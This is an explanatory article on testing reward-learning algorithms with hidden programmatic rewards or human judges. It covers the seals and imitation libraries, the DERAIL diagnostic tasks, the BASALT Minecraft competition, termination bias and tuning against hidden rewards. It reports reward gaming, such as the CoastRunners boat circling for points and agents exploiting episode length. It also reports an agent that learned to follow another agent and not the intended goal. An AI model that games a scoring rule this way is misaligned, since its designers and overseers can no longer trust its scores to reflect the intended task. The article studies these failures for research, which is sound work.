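# Testing reward learning with hidden programmatic rewards or with human judges

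## What the two kinds of test measure

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a goal from what people show or tell a system, instead of taking it from a formula that a programmer wrote. People may demonstrate a task, compare two attempts at it, or convey what they want in some other form. Researchers call the whole approach learning from human feedback. They have two main ways to check whether a system learned the goal its designers had in mind. They can write a goal in code, withhold it from the learning algorithm, and use it afterwards to score the result, or they can ask people to watch the trained systems and say which did the job better.

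### Rewards and returns

Both tests use terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn by trial and error. The agent is the program that chooses actions, and the environment is the world, usually simulated, that those actions affect. OpenAI's introductory guide *Key Concepts in RL* describes a reward as a number the agent receives that measures how good or bad the current state of the world is, and a policy as the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards over that run.

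*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) presents a suite of simple diagnostic tests. In one, the agent starts somewhere on a large grid, with a goal square nearby. Its reward at every step is minus the distance to the goal, counted in squares along the rows and columns. Suppose an episode lasts five steps and begins three squares from the goal, and the code measures the distance after each move. An agent that walks straight to the goal and stays there receives rewards of −2, −1, 0, 0 and 0, for a return of −3. One that first takes a step in the wrong direction, then walks straight to the goal, receives −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, for a return of −10. An agent that never moves gets a return of −15.

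This reward is programmatic, meaning a few lines of code compute it from the positions on the grid, so nobody has to watch the agent to know how well it did.

### Why people learn rewards instead of writing them

Most things people want from a machine are harder to write down than a distance. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, but it isn't clear which function. An engineer can write an approximation, but an agent may find a way to score well on it without doing what the engineer wanted.

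The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players understand the aim as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way round the track.

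The boat succeeded by the only measure in the system, and somebody had to watch it to discover that it wasn't racing. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps along the way to the real goal, and points out that this reward changed the best available policy into going in circles. A better training algorithm would not have helped, because it would only have made the boat circle more efficiently.

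Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the problem to how ordinary reinforcement learning uses the reward function. Training treats the function as the definition of correct behaviour in every possible situation, although it is only evidence, possibly flawed, about what the designers want. Other kinds of evidence can supplement or replace it. For the boat, OpenAI suggested demonstrations, since nearly all human players would try to complete the course, and thought that a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's behaviour might have been enough to stop the circling. Both were only proposals, and the case for them rests on other experiments, which use the two kinds of test.

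### Scoring with a hidden reward

The first kind of test uses a task that already has a programmatic reward and hides that reward from the learner. In imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning code, a wrapper around the environment replaces the original reward with a different one, typically the learned reward. According to imitation's *Developer Guide*, the wrapper records the original reward separately. The program therefore still calculates the hidden reward at every step, and anyone running the experiment can read it.

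To get feedback, Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and had them compare pairs of video clips that lasted a second or two. As a cheaper alternative, they also used a simulated labeller, a program that looks up the hidden reward of both clips and picks the clip with the higher reward. It would always choose the walk with a return of −3 over the one with −10 if shown the first two walks on the grid. Researchers can automate demonstrations too. Freire and colleagues took theirs from expert policies they had computed or programmed.

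From this feedback the algorithm learns either a policy or a reward. Behavioural cloning takes the direct route and trains the agent by supervised learning to copy what the demonstrator did in each situation. The method of Christiano and colleagues goes by way of a reward. A neural network assigns a number to each moment of a clip, and the totals for two clips A and B predict which of them a person will prefer:

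P(A preferred to B) = exp(total for A) / [exp(total for A) + exp(total for B)]

If the network's totals are 2 for A and 0 for B, it predicts that people will choose A about 88 percent of the time. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize this learned reward.

The researcher uses the hidden reward again only after training, to score the agent. They run the trained agent, add up the hidden reward over each episode, and usually rescale the average so that a randomly acting agent gets 0 and an expert gets 1. In the benchmark results in *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022), a random agent controlling Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, scored −356 and the expert scored 2,408. An agent trained by behavioural cloning scored 1,953, or about 0.84 on the rescaled measure.

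That result also helps distinguish seals from imitation, two commonly confused projects that have overlapping authors and that researchers often mention together. The robot and its hidden reward belong to seals, a set of environments, while the behavioural cloning code belongs to imitation, a library of algorithms. The *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes seals as containing small diagnostic tasks and adapted versions of standard benchmarks, on which one can run any suitable algorithm. The imitation library contained seven algorithms at the time of the 2022 paper, and its project page now lists eight. Despite its name, the library includes a method that does not imitate, the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues. Because seals is a set of environments rather than a competing method, it is a category mistake to say that a method "beat seals".

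### Scoring with human judges

The second kind of test is for tasks with no reward function to hide. Christiano and colleagues used an informal version of it in 2017, alongside the first kind. They stated a goal in ordinary language, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, had a person give feedback based on it, and presented videos of the result.

Shah and colleagues turned this into a competition, BASALT, in the building game Minecraft. Entrants receive a short written description of a task, such as making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it, along with an environment that returns no reward and a collection of demonstrations by human players. They can train an agent by nearly any method. The organisers then run the agents in newly generated worlds and record videos. A judge reads the same task description, looks at examples that show how good particular attempts are, watches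 videos of two agents, and says which did the task better. After many such matches, a rating system called TrueSkill uses the wins and losses to estimate each agent's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate.

A TrueSkill rating measures an agent relative to the others in the pool, whereas a return of −3 on the grid means the same thing whoever else took part. One entrant therefore finishes first even if all of them fail at the waterfall. To learn how far the winner is from doing the task properly, the organisers need to add a reference point to the pool, such as videos of a competent human player.

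Why not let a program do the judging and save the expense? Shah, summarising the competition in his *Alignment Newsletter*, answers that anyone could turn an automatic score into a reward function, and the purpose was to find tasks for which people can't write one. A reader objected that code could at least check parts of a task. Shah agreed that it was technically possible to score agents on internal game data that entrants weren't allowed to use, but the organisers had not thought of tasks of that sort that they liked as much. (Had they done so, they would have built a hidden-reward test inside Minecraft.)

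### Who has access to the scoring rule

In the first kind of test, the reward is hidden only from the learning algorithm. The researcher who chooses the algorithm's settings can read the reward code and check the return after every run. Freire and colleagues did this openly when they compared the returns from three modifications to a comparison-based method. This access is ideal for finding bugs, but someone training an agent on a task with no reward function has no return to check. Shah suspects that researchers overestimate their methods because they tune the settings against the true reward.

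With human judges, researchers have only partial knowledge of how their agents will be evaluated. Entrants can read the task description, and the BASALT proposal also included plans for a public leaderboard where entrants would compare one another's agents, partly to learn how raters judge. But they can't query the final judges after each change to the code. The judges may also be unable to explain the standard they apply. Shah and colleagues planned to ask them follow-up questions about specific features of each agent's performance, but conceded that a verdict might still depend on something the questions leave out.

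| | Hidden reward | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | No access to the rule; receives feedback, which a simulated labeller may compute from it | No access; there is no coded rule |
| Researcher who tunes the algorithm | Full access to the code and to the return of every run | Partial access, through the task description and practice comparisons |
| Evaluator | A program that contains the rule and applies it the same way each time | A person who applies the description using judgement that nobody has fully written down |

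### Intent, scoring rule and learned behaviour

The boat in the lagoon shows why it is useful to distinguish what the designer wants from what the scoring rule rewards. What the agent learned can differ from both. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish nearly the same three things, which they call the ideal, design and revealed specifications. In their example, a robot moves a mug. The ideal specification is that the mug reaches its new place within a certain time and nothing breaks. The design specification is the formula in the system, which might reward keeping a distance from other objects and penalise slowness or a wrong final position. The revealed specification is what the robot then does.

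In CoastRunners the gap lies between the first two, because the agent learned very well what the score rewarded, but the score was wrong. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure in which the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal. The agent was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training another agent, coloured red, always took the correct route, so following it worked. When the researchers swapped in a red agent that took a wrong route, the learner followed that one too, even as it collected negative reward, because it had learned to follow red.

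Neither kind of test would have caught this from the training episodes alone. The return was high, and a judge watching the videos would have seen an agent visiting spheres in the right order. Both tests score behaviour in the episodes that the testers chose to run, and the agent's goal has to be inferred from that behaviour.

Both kinds of test also measure the designer's intent only indirectly. Christiano and colleagues state that if a reward function generates a person's preferences, so that the person always prefers the clip with the higher total reward, then a successful agent ought to earn a high return on that function. A simulated labeller meets this condition by construction, but a real person's preferences may not. If OpenAI had hidden the CoastRunners score and used it to grade agents trained on human demonstrations, an agent that correctly inferred that it should finish the race,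 and did so in the normal way, would have received a lower grade than the boat that circled in the lagoon.

A human judge would presumably have marked that boat down, which is an advantage, but the verdict is still one person's judgement based on a paragraph and a video. Shah and colleagues accept that judges may overlook things the organisers care about or give weight to things that hardly matter. They don't consider this a serious problem for a competition, where entrants should be aiming at how the judges will rate them. They add that in a real application, one would also have to make sure the judges' ratings correlate with real-world value.

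## How tests with a hidden reward work

Researchers can take the task for a hidden-reward test from the seals benchmark suite. A program that reads the hidden reward normally provides the feedback, so they can repeat the test as often as their computers allow without asking people for demonstrations or comparisons.

### The tasks in seals

Each diagnostic task in seals checks one ability or exposes one kind of mistake. Gleave and colleagues use the term "renovated environments" for benchmarks they adapted to suit a learner without access to the reward.

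Some of these changes remove side channels that can reveal the goal in an ordinary benchmark, such as a score on the screen or an episode that stops when the robot falls over. Others add information, because a learner can hardly work out a reward that depends on something it never observes. The agent's observations in seals are therefore meant to contain everything the reward code uses.

The imitation library's benchmark uses five renovated environments, all of them robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Ant has four legs, Walker two and Hopper one. Half Cheetah is a flat, two-legged runner, and Swimmer is a jointed chain that wriggles through a fluid. Each robot earns its reward mainly by moving forward. In the seals versions, as Gleave and colleagues describe them in the benchmark paper, the agent always observes its position, and the episode keeps running even if the robot gets into a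 state that the original code counts as unhealthy. (Half Cheetah and Swimmer never stopped early in the first place.)

The Atari games in seals are less thoroughly adapted. According to seals' *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, the games have episodes of constant length, but most still show the agent the score. HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases* lists a later update that masks the score in seven games.

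### Where the feedback comes from

Someone who hides a reward can also use it to create an expert demonstrator. Freire and colleagues did this for tasks with a limited number of states by using value iteration, which calculates the highest return obtainable from every state. The expert then takes the action that leads to the highest return. For the other tasks, they wrote the expert's rule by hand. They gave each algorithm as many demonstration steps as training steps, which was 500,000 of each in their main experiment. No human would have the patience to demonstrate that many steps, or do so with as few mistakes.

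Simulated robots are too complicated for value iteration, so the expert is usually another trained agent. The quick-start example for the imitation library, reproduced on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, uses a simulated pendulum. It trains an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning, records the agent's behaviour, and then trains the imitation algorithms on the recordings.

Comparisons are easier still to produce, but a simulated labeller that always picks the clip with the higher hidden reward never makes a mistake, and people do. The imitation library therefore lets its labeller choose wrongly some of the time. The GitHub user timokau (2023), in *SyntheticGatherer often gives nearly deterministic feedback*, wrote out the rule, in which R(A) is the hidden return of clip A:

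P(A preferred) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

The number β sets how reliable the labeller is. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(βR(A)) leaves 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference)), so only the difference between the two returns matters. If A's return is higher by 1, a labeller with β = 1 picks A with probability 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 0.73. With β = 5 the probability rises to 0.993, and with β = 0 it is 0.5.

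This formula has the same form as the one the comparison method uses to predict a person's choices, except that R is now the hidden reward instead of the network's estimate. According to imitation's *Preference Comparisons*, the learner assumes that its labels come from exactly this model, known as the Bradley–Terry model. Learning from a simulated labeller is therefore easier than learning from people.

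The mistakes can also become very rare in practice, as timokau complained. At the library's default of β = 1, a difference of 4 in total reward gives the better clip a probability of 0.98. Clips last 100 steps by default, so two clips whose rewards differ by 0.1 per step differ by 10 in total, and the labeller errs about once in 22,000 comparisons. timokau suggested rescaling the returns first or replacing the formula with a different set of simulated teachers. A researcher can also adjust imitation's temperature setting, which is 1/β. A temperature of zero removes the mistakes entirely.

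According to the documentation, the library can gather only simulated labels, though it could support human labels in future. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues found that the most common kind of simulated label is a good substitute for a crowd's labels under some circumstances.

### Three diagnostic tasks

The diagnostic tasks come from the DERAIL suite. Freire and colleagues compare them to unit tests, the small checks programmers run on individual pieces of software. They wanted each task to be as simple as possible and test one thing, and the full set to cover many abilities.

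RiskyPath has four states. From the start, one action takes the agent to a middle state worth nothing, and from there it can step to the goal, which is worth 1. The other action is a shortcut. Half the time it leads straight to the goal, and half the time to a trap worth −100. Counting only the reward for arriving, the safe path returns 1, and the shortcut returns on average

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5

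Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. The maximum-entropy version assumes that a demonstrator follows any particular path with probability proportional to exp(return of that path). It can infer that the reward favours the shortcut even though the expert always takes the safe path.

In the full task, the agent stays where it lands and collects the same reward at each remaining step of a short episode. A lucky shortcut reaches the goal one step sooner than the safe path, so it earns 1 more. The assumption therefore makes the lucky shortcut e (about 2.7) times as likely as the safe path and gives the disastrous shortcut a probability of almost zero, as if the demonstrator could choose the outcome of a coin toss. A later version, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, models the demonstrator's decisions one at a time and takes the probabilities of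 their outcomes from the environment. In the DERAIL experiment, the older algorithm scored poorly on RiskyPath and the newer one did well, as the theory predicts.

InitShift concerns what demonstrations leave out. The environment is a tree with two choices in a row, left or right. The two endings on the left side are worth 1 and −1, and the two on the right side are worth −1 and 2. The expert starts at the root and goes right twice to collect the 2. The learner, however, starts on the left branch. It has one choice to make, between going left for 1 and going right for −1, and the expert has never been there. (seals' *Diagnostic Tasks* accordingly lists separate training and test versions of the task.)

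No number of demonstrations would settle this choice. Some algorithms did worse than guessing because they learned a reward for actions as well as states. The expert had only gone right, so these algorithms tended to give a positive reward for going right, which is the wrong move on the left branch. Always going right returns −1, whereas guessing averages 0. Algorithms that learned a reward for states alone scored closer to 0.

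A learner that uses comparisons has no such difficulty, because the labeller compares episodes that the learner produced, and these eventually include episodes ending at each of the two leaves. Their returns differ by 2, so a labeller with β = 1 would pick the better one 88 percent of the time, and a few answers would be enough. The comparison method was the only algorithm that succeeded on InitShift. The others failed because their data lacked the information they needed, not because of a bug.

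In Branching the advantage is reversed, and the comparison method scored below the demonstration-based ones. The agent makes ten choices in a row between two options and earns a reward only if all ten are right, because one wrong choice leads to a dead end. Learners with demonstrations can copy the correct sequence, but learners with comparisons first have to find it, because two failed attempts both return 0 and a preference between them carries no information. An agent that always chose at random would succeed on average once in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, episodes, which is about 49 times in 500,000 steps, or 50,000 episodes. The comparison agent instead trains on whatever reward the network has learned so far, and Freire and colleagues note that it needs to reach the goal several times before that reward changes much.

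### One algorithm, several implementations

The 2020 experiment covered six kinds of algorithm. Four have appeared already: behavioural cloning, the comparison method, and the two entropy-based methods from RiskyPath, which could run only on the smallest tasks. The other two are adversarial. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the agent for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses the same setup but structures the discriminator so that a reward function can be extracted from it.

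Freire and colleagues also trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on the true reward, to show how hard each task is when nothing is hidden. They ran everything for 500,000 steps with 15 random seeds (separate runs that differ only in their random numbers) and left most settings at their default values. They rescaled the average returns in the usual way, so that 0 is random performance and 1 is optimal.

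The most surprising differences were between implementations of the same algorithm. In a task called Parabola, the agent moves sideways at constant speed and adjusts its height to trace a curve. The imitation library's version of AIRL came close to the expert on this task, while another published version did worse than an agent acting at random. Of the three implementations of GAIL, the one from the Stable Baselines library scored well below the other two on four of the tasks. The three also differed in termination bias, with two prolonging episodes and one cutting them short.

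Such gaps matter when a new method has to outperform an old one. A researcher who used the weak GAIL code as a baseline could have reported beating GAIL without improving on the algorithm. Gleave and colleagues cite the risk of spurious positive results against weak baselines as a reason for building a carefully tested library.

Behavioural cloning tended to either match the expert or fail almost completely. It did very well on NoisyObs, where the agent must walk to the centre of a small grid and sees its coordinates alongside 20 irrelevant random numbers. It also matched the expert on LargestSum, where the agent sees 50 numbers and must say which half has the larger sum. It was close to random on Parabola and on Sort, where the agent must put four random numbers in order by swapping them.

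Freire and colleagues conjecture that behavioural cloning has more trouble with unfamiliar states than methods that learn a reward, since a learned reward pushes the agent towards a goal. That is plausible but doesn't fully explain the results, because behavioural cloning also reached expert level on the large grid, where most starting positions are new to the learner. They suggest that the grid's discrete positions and moves may make it easier to generalise over.

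An average over all the tasks would have hidden most of this. A researcher who sees a good score on LargestSum and a bad one on Sort knows roughly where to look for the fault, whereas a robot that falls over could be failing for many reasons. But the diagnostic tasks are less realistic, so an algorithm that passes them lacks certain known defects but may still do badly on more complicated tasks.

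### Repairing the comparison method

The comparison method gave the least consistent results. On the same task, some seeds reached expert level and others did little better than chance. Freire and colleagues suspected that the labeller was seeing too little variety.

Suppose that midway through training the agent happens to reach a new state with a high hidden reward. The network has no data about this state, so its prediction there is arbitrary and probably lower than for a mediocre state the labeller has already approved. Training then steers the agent away from the new state. Because the clips come from the agent's own behaviour, the labeller rarely sees that state again, and the error never gets corrected.

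They found a hint of this in NoisyObs when they varied the amount of irrelevant noise in a slightly larger grid, with 24 seeds and three million steps per run. The average return was higher with 50 noise values than with 5 or 500. With 5, the runs varied greatly, and with 500, even the best runs did badly. They guess that a moderate amount of noise keeps the agent's behaviour varied, which gives the labeller more to compare, while a large amount hides the information the network needs.

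Freire and colleagues then tried three modifications:

- They slowed down the agent's training, so that its behaviour stayed random for longer.
- They made the agent take a random action a tenth of the time while it was producing clips for comparison.
- They paid the agent a bonus for situations that had rarely appeared in earlier comparisons.

Slower training, occasional random actions and the bonus all raised the return on Branching, though slower training raised it only a little. The random actions worked best overall. With them, the method did about as well as the original on every task and much better on some. The bonus also helped on LargestSum, but with it the agent did poorly on Parabola and the large grid. Freire and colleagues think the agent spent too much effort exploring there. If the test had been a single complicated benchmark, the benefit and the harm might have cancelled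 out, and the bonus would have looked useless.

The experiments took several hundred short training runs and no human labels. If people had judged the clips, each new modification would have required new comparisons for every seed, because the clips depend on what the agent does. The imitation library now has a comparable option for taking a chosen share of the clips from partly random behaviour. The example in its documentation sets this share to 5 percent.

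### The benchmark on simulated robots

Two years after DERAIL, Gleave and colleagues benchmarked four of the imitation library's seven algorithms (behavioural cloning, GAIL, AIRL and DAgger) on the five robots. DAgger extends behavioural cloning by letting the learner act while the expert supplies the right action for the situations the learner gets into. The team trained each algorithm five times on each robot and collected about 50 episodes per run.

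According to imitation's *Release Notes*, the library's first stable release, in October 2023, came with tuned settings and new benchmark runs. The library's *Benchmark Summary* gives scores for the same four algorithms, with ten runs each, on newer versions of the same robots. Each cell in the table below shows the 2022 score followed by the later one, both on the same rescaled measure.

| | GAIL | AIRL | Behavioural cloning | DAgger |
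|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.09 / 0.98 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.88 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.63 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 1.19 / 1.02 |
| Hopper | 1.01 / 0.94 | 1.02 / 0.92 | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.19 / 1.01 |
| Swimmer | 0.99 / 0.85 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| Walker | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.28 / 0.46 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Most of the 2022 scores were near 1, except those for AIRL on Ant and Walker and for DAgger on Hopper. Scores can exceed 1 because the expert is good but not perfect. Gleave and colleagues pointed out that the original papers had never tested AIRL on Walker or DAgger on Hopper, so these algorithms might be bad at those tasks. AIRL's inventors had reported success on Ant, but with a customised version of the robot.

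The later runs undermine that explanation for DAgger, whose score on Hopper rose from 0.19 to 1.01. AIRL also recovered on Ant, but it remained weak on Walker and became unreliable on Half Cheetah, where the standard deviation across the ten runs was 0.41. AIRL's mean score over all five robots is 0.79, but the mean for the middle half of the runs is 0.92, so most runs went well and a minority failed badly.

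It is hard to say what fixed the earlier failures, because both the settings and the environments changed between the two benchmarks. On Hopper, a return of about 204 counts as matching the expert in the later results, while the 2022 expert scored 2,631. Only the rescaled scores are worth comparing, and even those compare an algorithm with two different experts on two versions of the task. Still, the table is a reason not to judge an algorithm by one bad score.

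Neither benchmark includes the comparison method, although the library does. The 2020 experiment is still the main source of evidence about learning from comparisons on seals tasks.

Neither project has changed much recently. The latest release of imitation, version 1.0.1, came out in January 2025, according to RepositoryStats. It mostly fixed bugs and improved the documentation, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of imitation*. By its own description, seals is still an early beta. When Ecosyste.ms last checked the seals code, in June 2025, the most recent change was from September 2023.

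That inactivity affects one of the main attractions of a hidden reward, that anyone can rerun the test and get comparable scores. The reward code scores consistently, but it depends on other software. Ecosyste.ms' *HumanCompatibleAI/seals issues and pull requests* includes an unresolved report that seals doesn't work with MuJoCo 3.1.1, so anyone who wants to repeat the robot benchmark may first have to install an older version of the simulator.

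## How a hidden reward leaks or is tuned against

If an agent has another way to find out what a hidden reward favours, a high return on that reward doesn't show that the agent learned from its feedback. On some standard benchmarks, agents that get no feedback do surprisingly well.

### Scoring well without feedback

The clearest case involves GAIL, the adversarial method from the DERAIL experiment. Its discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and a common version of GAIL gives the agent a reward of −log(1 − D) at each step. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) left the discriminator untrained and fixed D at 0.5, so every step earned the same reward of log 2, or about 0.69. The agent had no demonstrations to learn from, but on Hopper, the one-legged robot, it still reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the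 expert's.

It managed this because an episode in the original Hopper ends as soon as the robot falls over. An agent that receives 0.69 per step therefore collects the most by staying upright. Hopper's hidden reward also includes a bonus of 1 for every step the robot survives, for up to 1,000 steps. Shah describes the resulting agent as standing still, which earns the bonus without any hopping.

The constant reward also outperformed behavioural cloning in the same experiment. That comparison is a little unfair, because Kostrikov and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration, which makes imitation harder. They note that behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL when trained on the full demonstrations. Still, anyone who tests a new version of GAIL on the original Hopper can't assume that the first third of the expert's score comes from learning from the demonstrations.

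Atari games have a similar problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on curiosity alone, without the game's reward, in 54 standard environments, including the Atari suite. An agent's reward was the error in its own predictions, so it did best by seeking out things it couldn't yet predict. The agents still performed well, and in many games the curiosity reward agreed closely with the designers' reward.

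Shah and colleagues attribute this to how the games work. In many of them, a player who doesn't take the actions that lead to winning gets stuck or dies, so an agent has to play fairly well to see anything new. Their example is Pong, where you either hit the ball back or die. When an environment has so few sensible goals, a high score is weak evidence that the agent inferred the right one from feedback.

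### Termination bias

The constant reward helped on Hopper because it was positive. Many implementations of imitation learning implicitly assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends. A reward that is always positive, such as −log(1 − D), therefore gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode. Another common formula, log D, is always negative and gives the agent a reason to end the episode as soon as it can. This tendency to prolong or cut short episodes regardless of the goal is called termination bias.

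Kostrikov and colleagues show with a three-state example that training the discriminator doesn't remove the bias. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. A slower agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, and to state 2 again before reaching the goal.

The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so even the best possible discriminator gives it D = 0.5 and a reward of 0.69. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the agent's, which gives D = 2/3 and a reward of log 3, or 1.10. The expert never moves from 2 back to 1, so that move earns 0. Without the slight discount that Kostrikov and colleagues apply to later rewards, the totals are:

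Expert's route: 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79

Detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.69 + 1.10 = 2.48

The agent therefore earns more by walking in a circle than by copying the expert, even at a typical discount of 0.99 per step. Kostrikov and colleagues saw the same failure when a simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few frames as possible. An agent trained with this formula still failed completely with 600 demonstrations.

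AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but early in training it is mostly negative because the discriminator can easily distinguish the clumsy agent from the expert. Agents then often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

Freire and colleagues turned the three-state example into two diagnostic tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−. The agent can go back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or move from the second state to a third that ends the episode. The reward for each step is 1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. An agent that leaves at the first opportunity takes two steps, one that stays takes ten, and one that acts at random takes 3.9 on average. The best possible return is therefore 10 in EarlyTerm+ and −2 in EarlyTerm−.

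An algorithm that learned from the demonstrations would do well on both tasks, but each of the three implementations of GAIL did well on only one. The versions from the imitation library and Stable Baselines matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The version published by Justin Fu, the lead author of the AIRL paper, reached expert level on EarlyTerm− and did worse than random on EarlyTerm+. If Freire and colleagues had included only EarlyTerm+, they would have missed the failures of two of the three implementations.

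The comparison method was unreliable on both tasks for a different reason. Some runs matched the expert and others did no better than chance. The code compares clips of equal length, which on these tasks always have the same hidden return, so the comparisons can't show whether an extra step is good or bad. The reward network keeps its random initial values, which sometimes happen to produce the right behaviour in an environment this simple.

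### What the repairs in seals leave behind

Termination bias can be fixed in the algorithm or in the test. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed it in the algorithm by adding a marker to the observation that shows when the episode is over, so that the discriminator can learn a reward for having finished. If the expert finishes quickly, finishing becomes valuable. With this change, the agent learned the robot-arm tasks from human demonstrations, even though these were noisy and not always optimal.

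The seals suite changes the test instead. In its renovated environments, nothing the agent does can lengthen or shorten an episode. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, a constant reward of log 2 per step adds up to 693 whether the robot runs, stands still or lies on the ground. The agent then has no reason to prefer any of these, so the shortcut on Hopper disappears.

A visible score, the other side channel that Gleave and colleagues set out to remove, would also help an agent. Suppose a discriminator sees game screens from an expert with 5,000 points and from an agent with 200. It can tell them apart by the digits alone and reward the agent for making the digits look right. The agent would then pursue points even though the demonstrations had not conveyed which behaviour was good.

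The seals environments also let the agent observe everything the reward depends on, since two situations that look identical to the learner could otherwise earn different rewards.

These repairs can't make an environment's goal hard to guess. All five robots in the imitation benchmark earn their reward mainly by moving forward, so an algorithm with an accidental tendency to keep moving could do well on all of them. A curious agent might still do well in Atari with a constant episode length, because if the game sends the player back to the start after each death, the agent has to stay alive to see something new. Shah and colleagues concluded that a test of learning from human feedback needs an open world with many possible goals, which is one reason they chose Minecraft.

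Fixed-length episodes also hide termination bias without removing it. A GAIL implementation that prolongs episodes could reach expert level on every seals robot task and still be slow to finish a real task that ends on completion. Benchmarks therefore still need tasks like EarlyTerm alongside the renovated ones.

Requiring everything to be observable also limits what a benchmark can test. People often care about things a machine's sensors don't pick up, and the benchmark can't show how an algorithm handles those cases.

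### Choosing settings by the hidden reward

Researchers can still see the hidden return after the environment is changed. Learning algorithms have many hyperparameters, the settings a person chooses before training, such as how quickly the agent's policy changes. Researchers commonly train agents with many combinations of settings and keep the combination that gives the highest hidden return. Information about the reward then reaches the agent through the settings, although the algorithm never receives the reward itself.

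In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (2021), Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues object that using the hidden reward to choose hyperparameters is unrealistic, because someone who had the reward function could train an agent on it directly and would not need imitation.

To find out how much the practice matters, they trained more than 10,000 agents with three algorithms: behavioural cloning, an adversarial method similar to GAIL, and Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL). PWIL uses no discriminator and rewards the agent for bringing its overall pattern of states and actions closer to the expert's. Five of the tasks used simulated robots that walk or run. The other four came from the Adroit suite, in which a robot hand opens a door, hammers a nail, turns a pen or moves an object.

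For each algorithm and task, Hussenot and colleagues drew 100 combinations of settings. They then simulated a practitioner who tries 25 of these and keeps the best. They repeated this simulation 100 times for each of several ways of choosing the best.

When the practitioner chose by hidden return, all three algorithms came close to the expert or beat it on almost every task. On the pen task, behavioural cloning did significantly better than the expert. Hussenot and colleagues argue that an algorithm that only tries to mimic shouldn't do this, and attribute the result to the selection. Some imperfect copies will happen to get higher returns than the expert, and a practitioner who can see the returns will pick those.

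The practitioner could instead use measures that don't require the reward, but all three algorithms did much worse this way on the Adroit tasks. Results tuned on the hidden reward can therefore greatly overstate what a user would get. This supports Shah's suspicion about tuning, which he compares to a case where language models seemed better at learning from a few examples than they were, because researchers had tuned the prompts on many examples.

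The best substitute was state divergence, which measures how far the states the agent visits are from those in the demonstrations. When the practitioner used it to choose both the algorithm and its settings, the agents earned about as much reward as the demonstrator on both sets of tasks. A simpler measure, which compares the agent's actions with the demonstrator's in the situations the demonstrator encountered, did worse because it ignores where the agent's own mistakes lead.

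Choosing by total learned reward also worked poorly. In adversarial training the learned reward keeps changing, so a total of 600 in one run may not be better than 500 in another.

State divergence makes realistic tuning possible, at least under favourable conditions. In these experiments, the agents could observe the whole state, and the demonstrations for the walking and running robots came from an agent trained on the hidden reward. Hussenot and colleagues leave imperfect demonstrations and learning from images as open problems.

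Another approach is to tune on a task whose reward is known and use the same settings on the task of interest. The table below shows the results of choosing the settings on Hopper. In this version of the usual rescaled measure, a score of 1 is the average return of the demonstrations.

| Settings chosen on Hopper | Hopper | Half Cheetah | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial method | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
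| PWIL | 1.18 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

The adversarial method scored 0.12 on Ant with settings chosen on Hopper, compared with 1.03 with settings chosen on Ant. Someone who saw only the second number would badly misjudge how the method might do on a new problem. Choosing settings on several tasks helped, but even using all the other tasks in the suite worked less well than choosing settings by state divergence on the task of interest.

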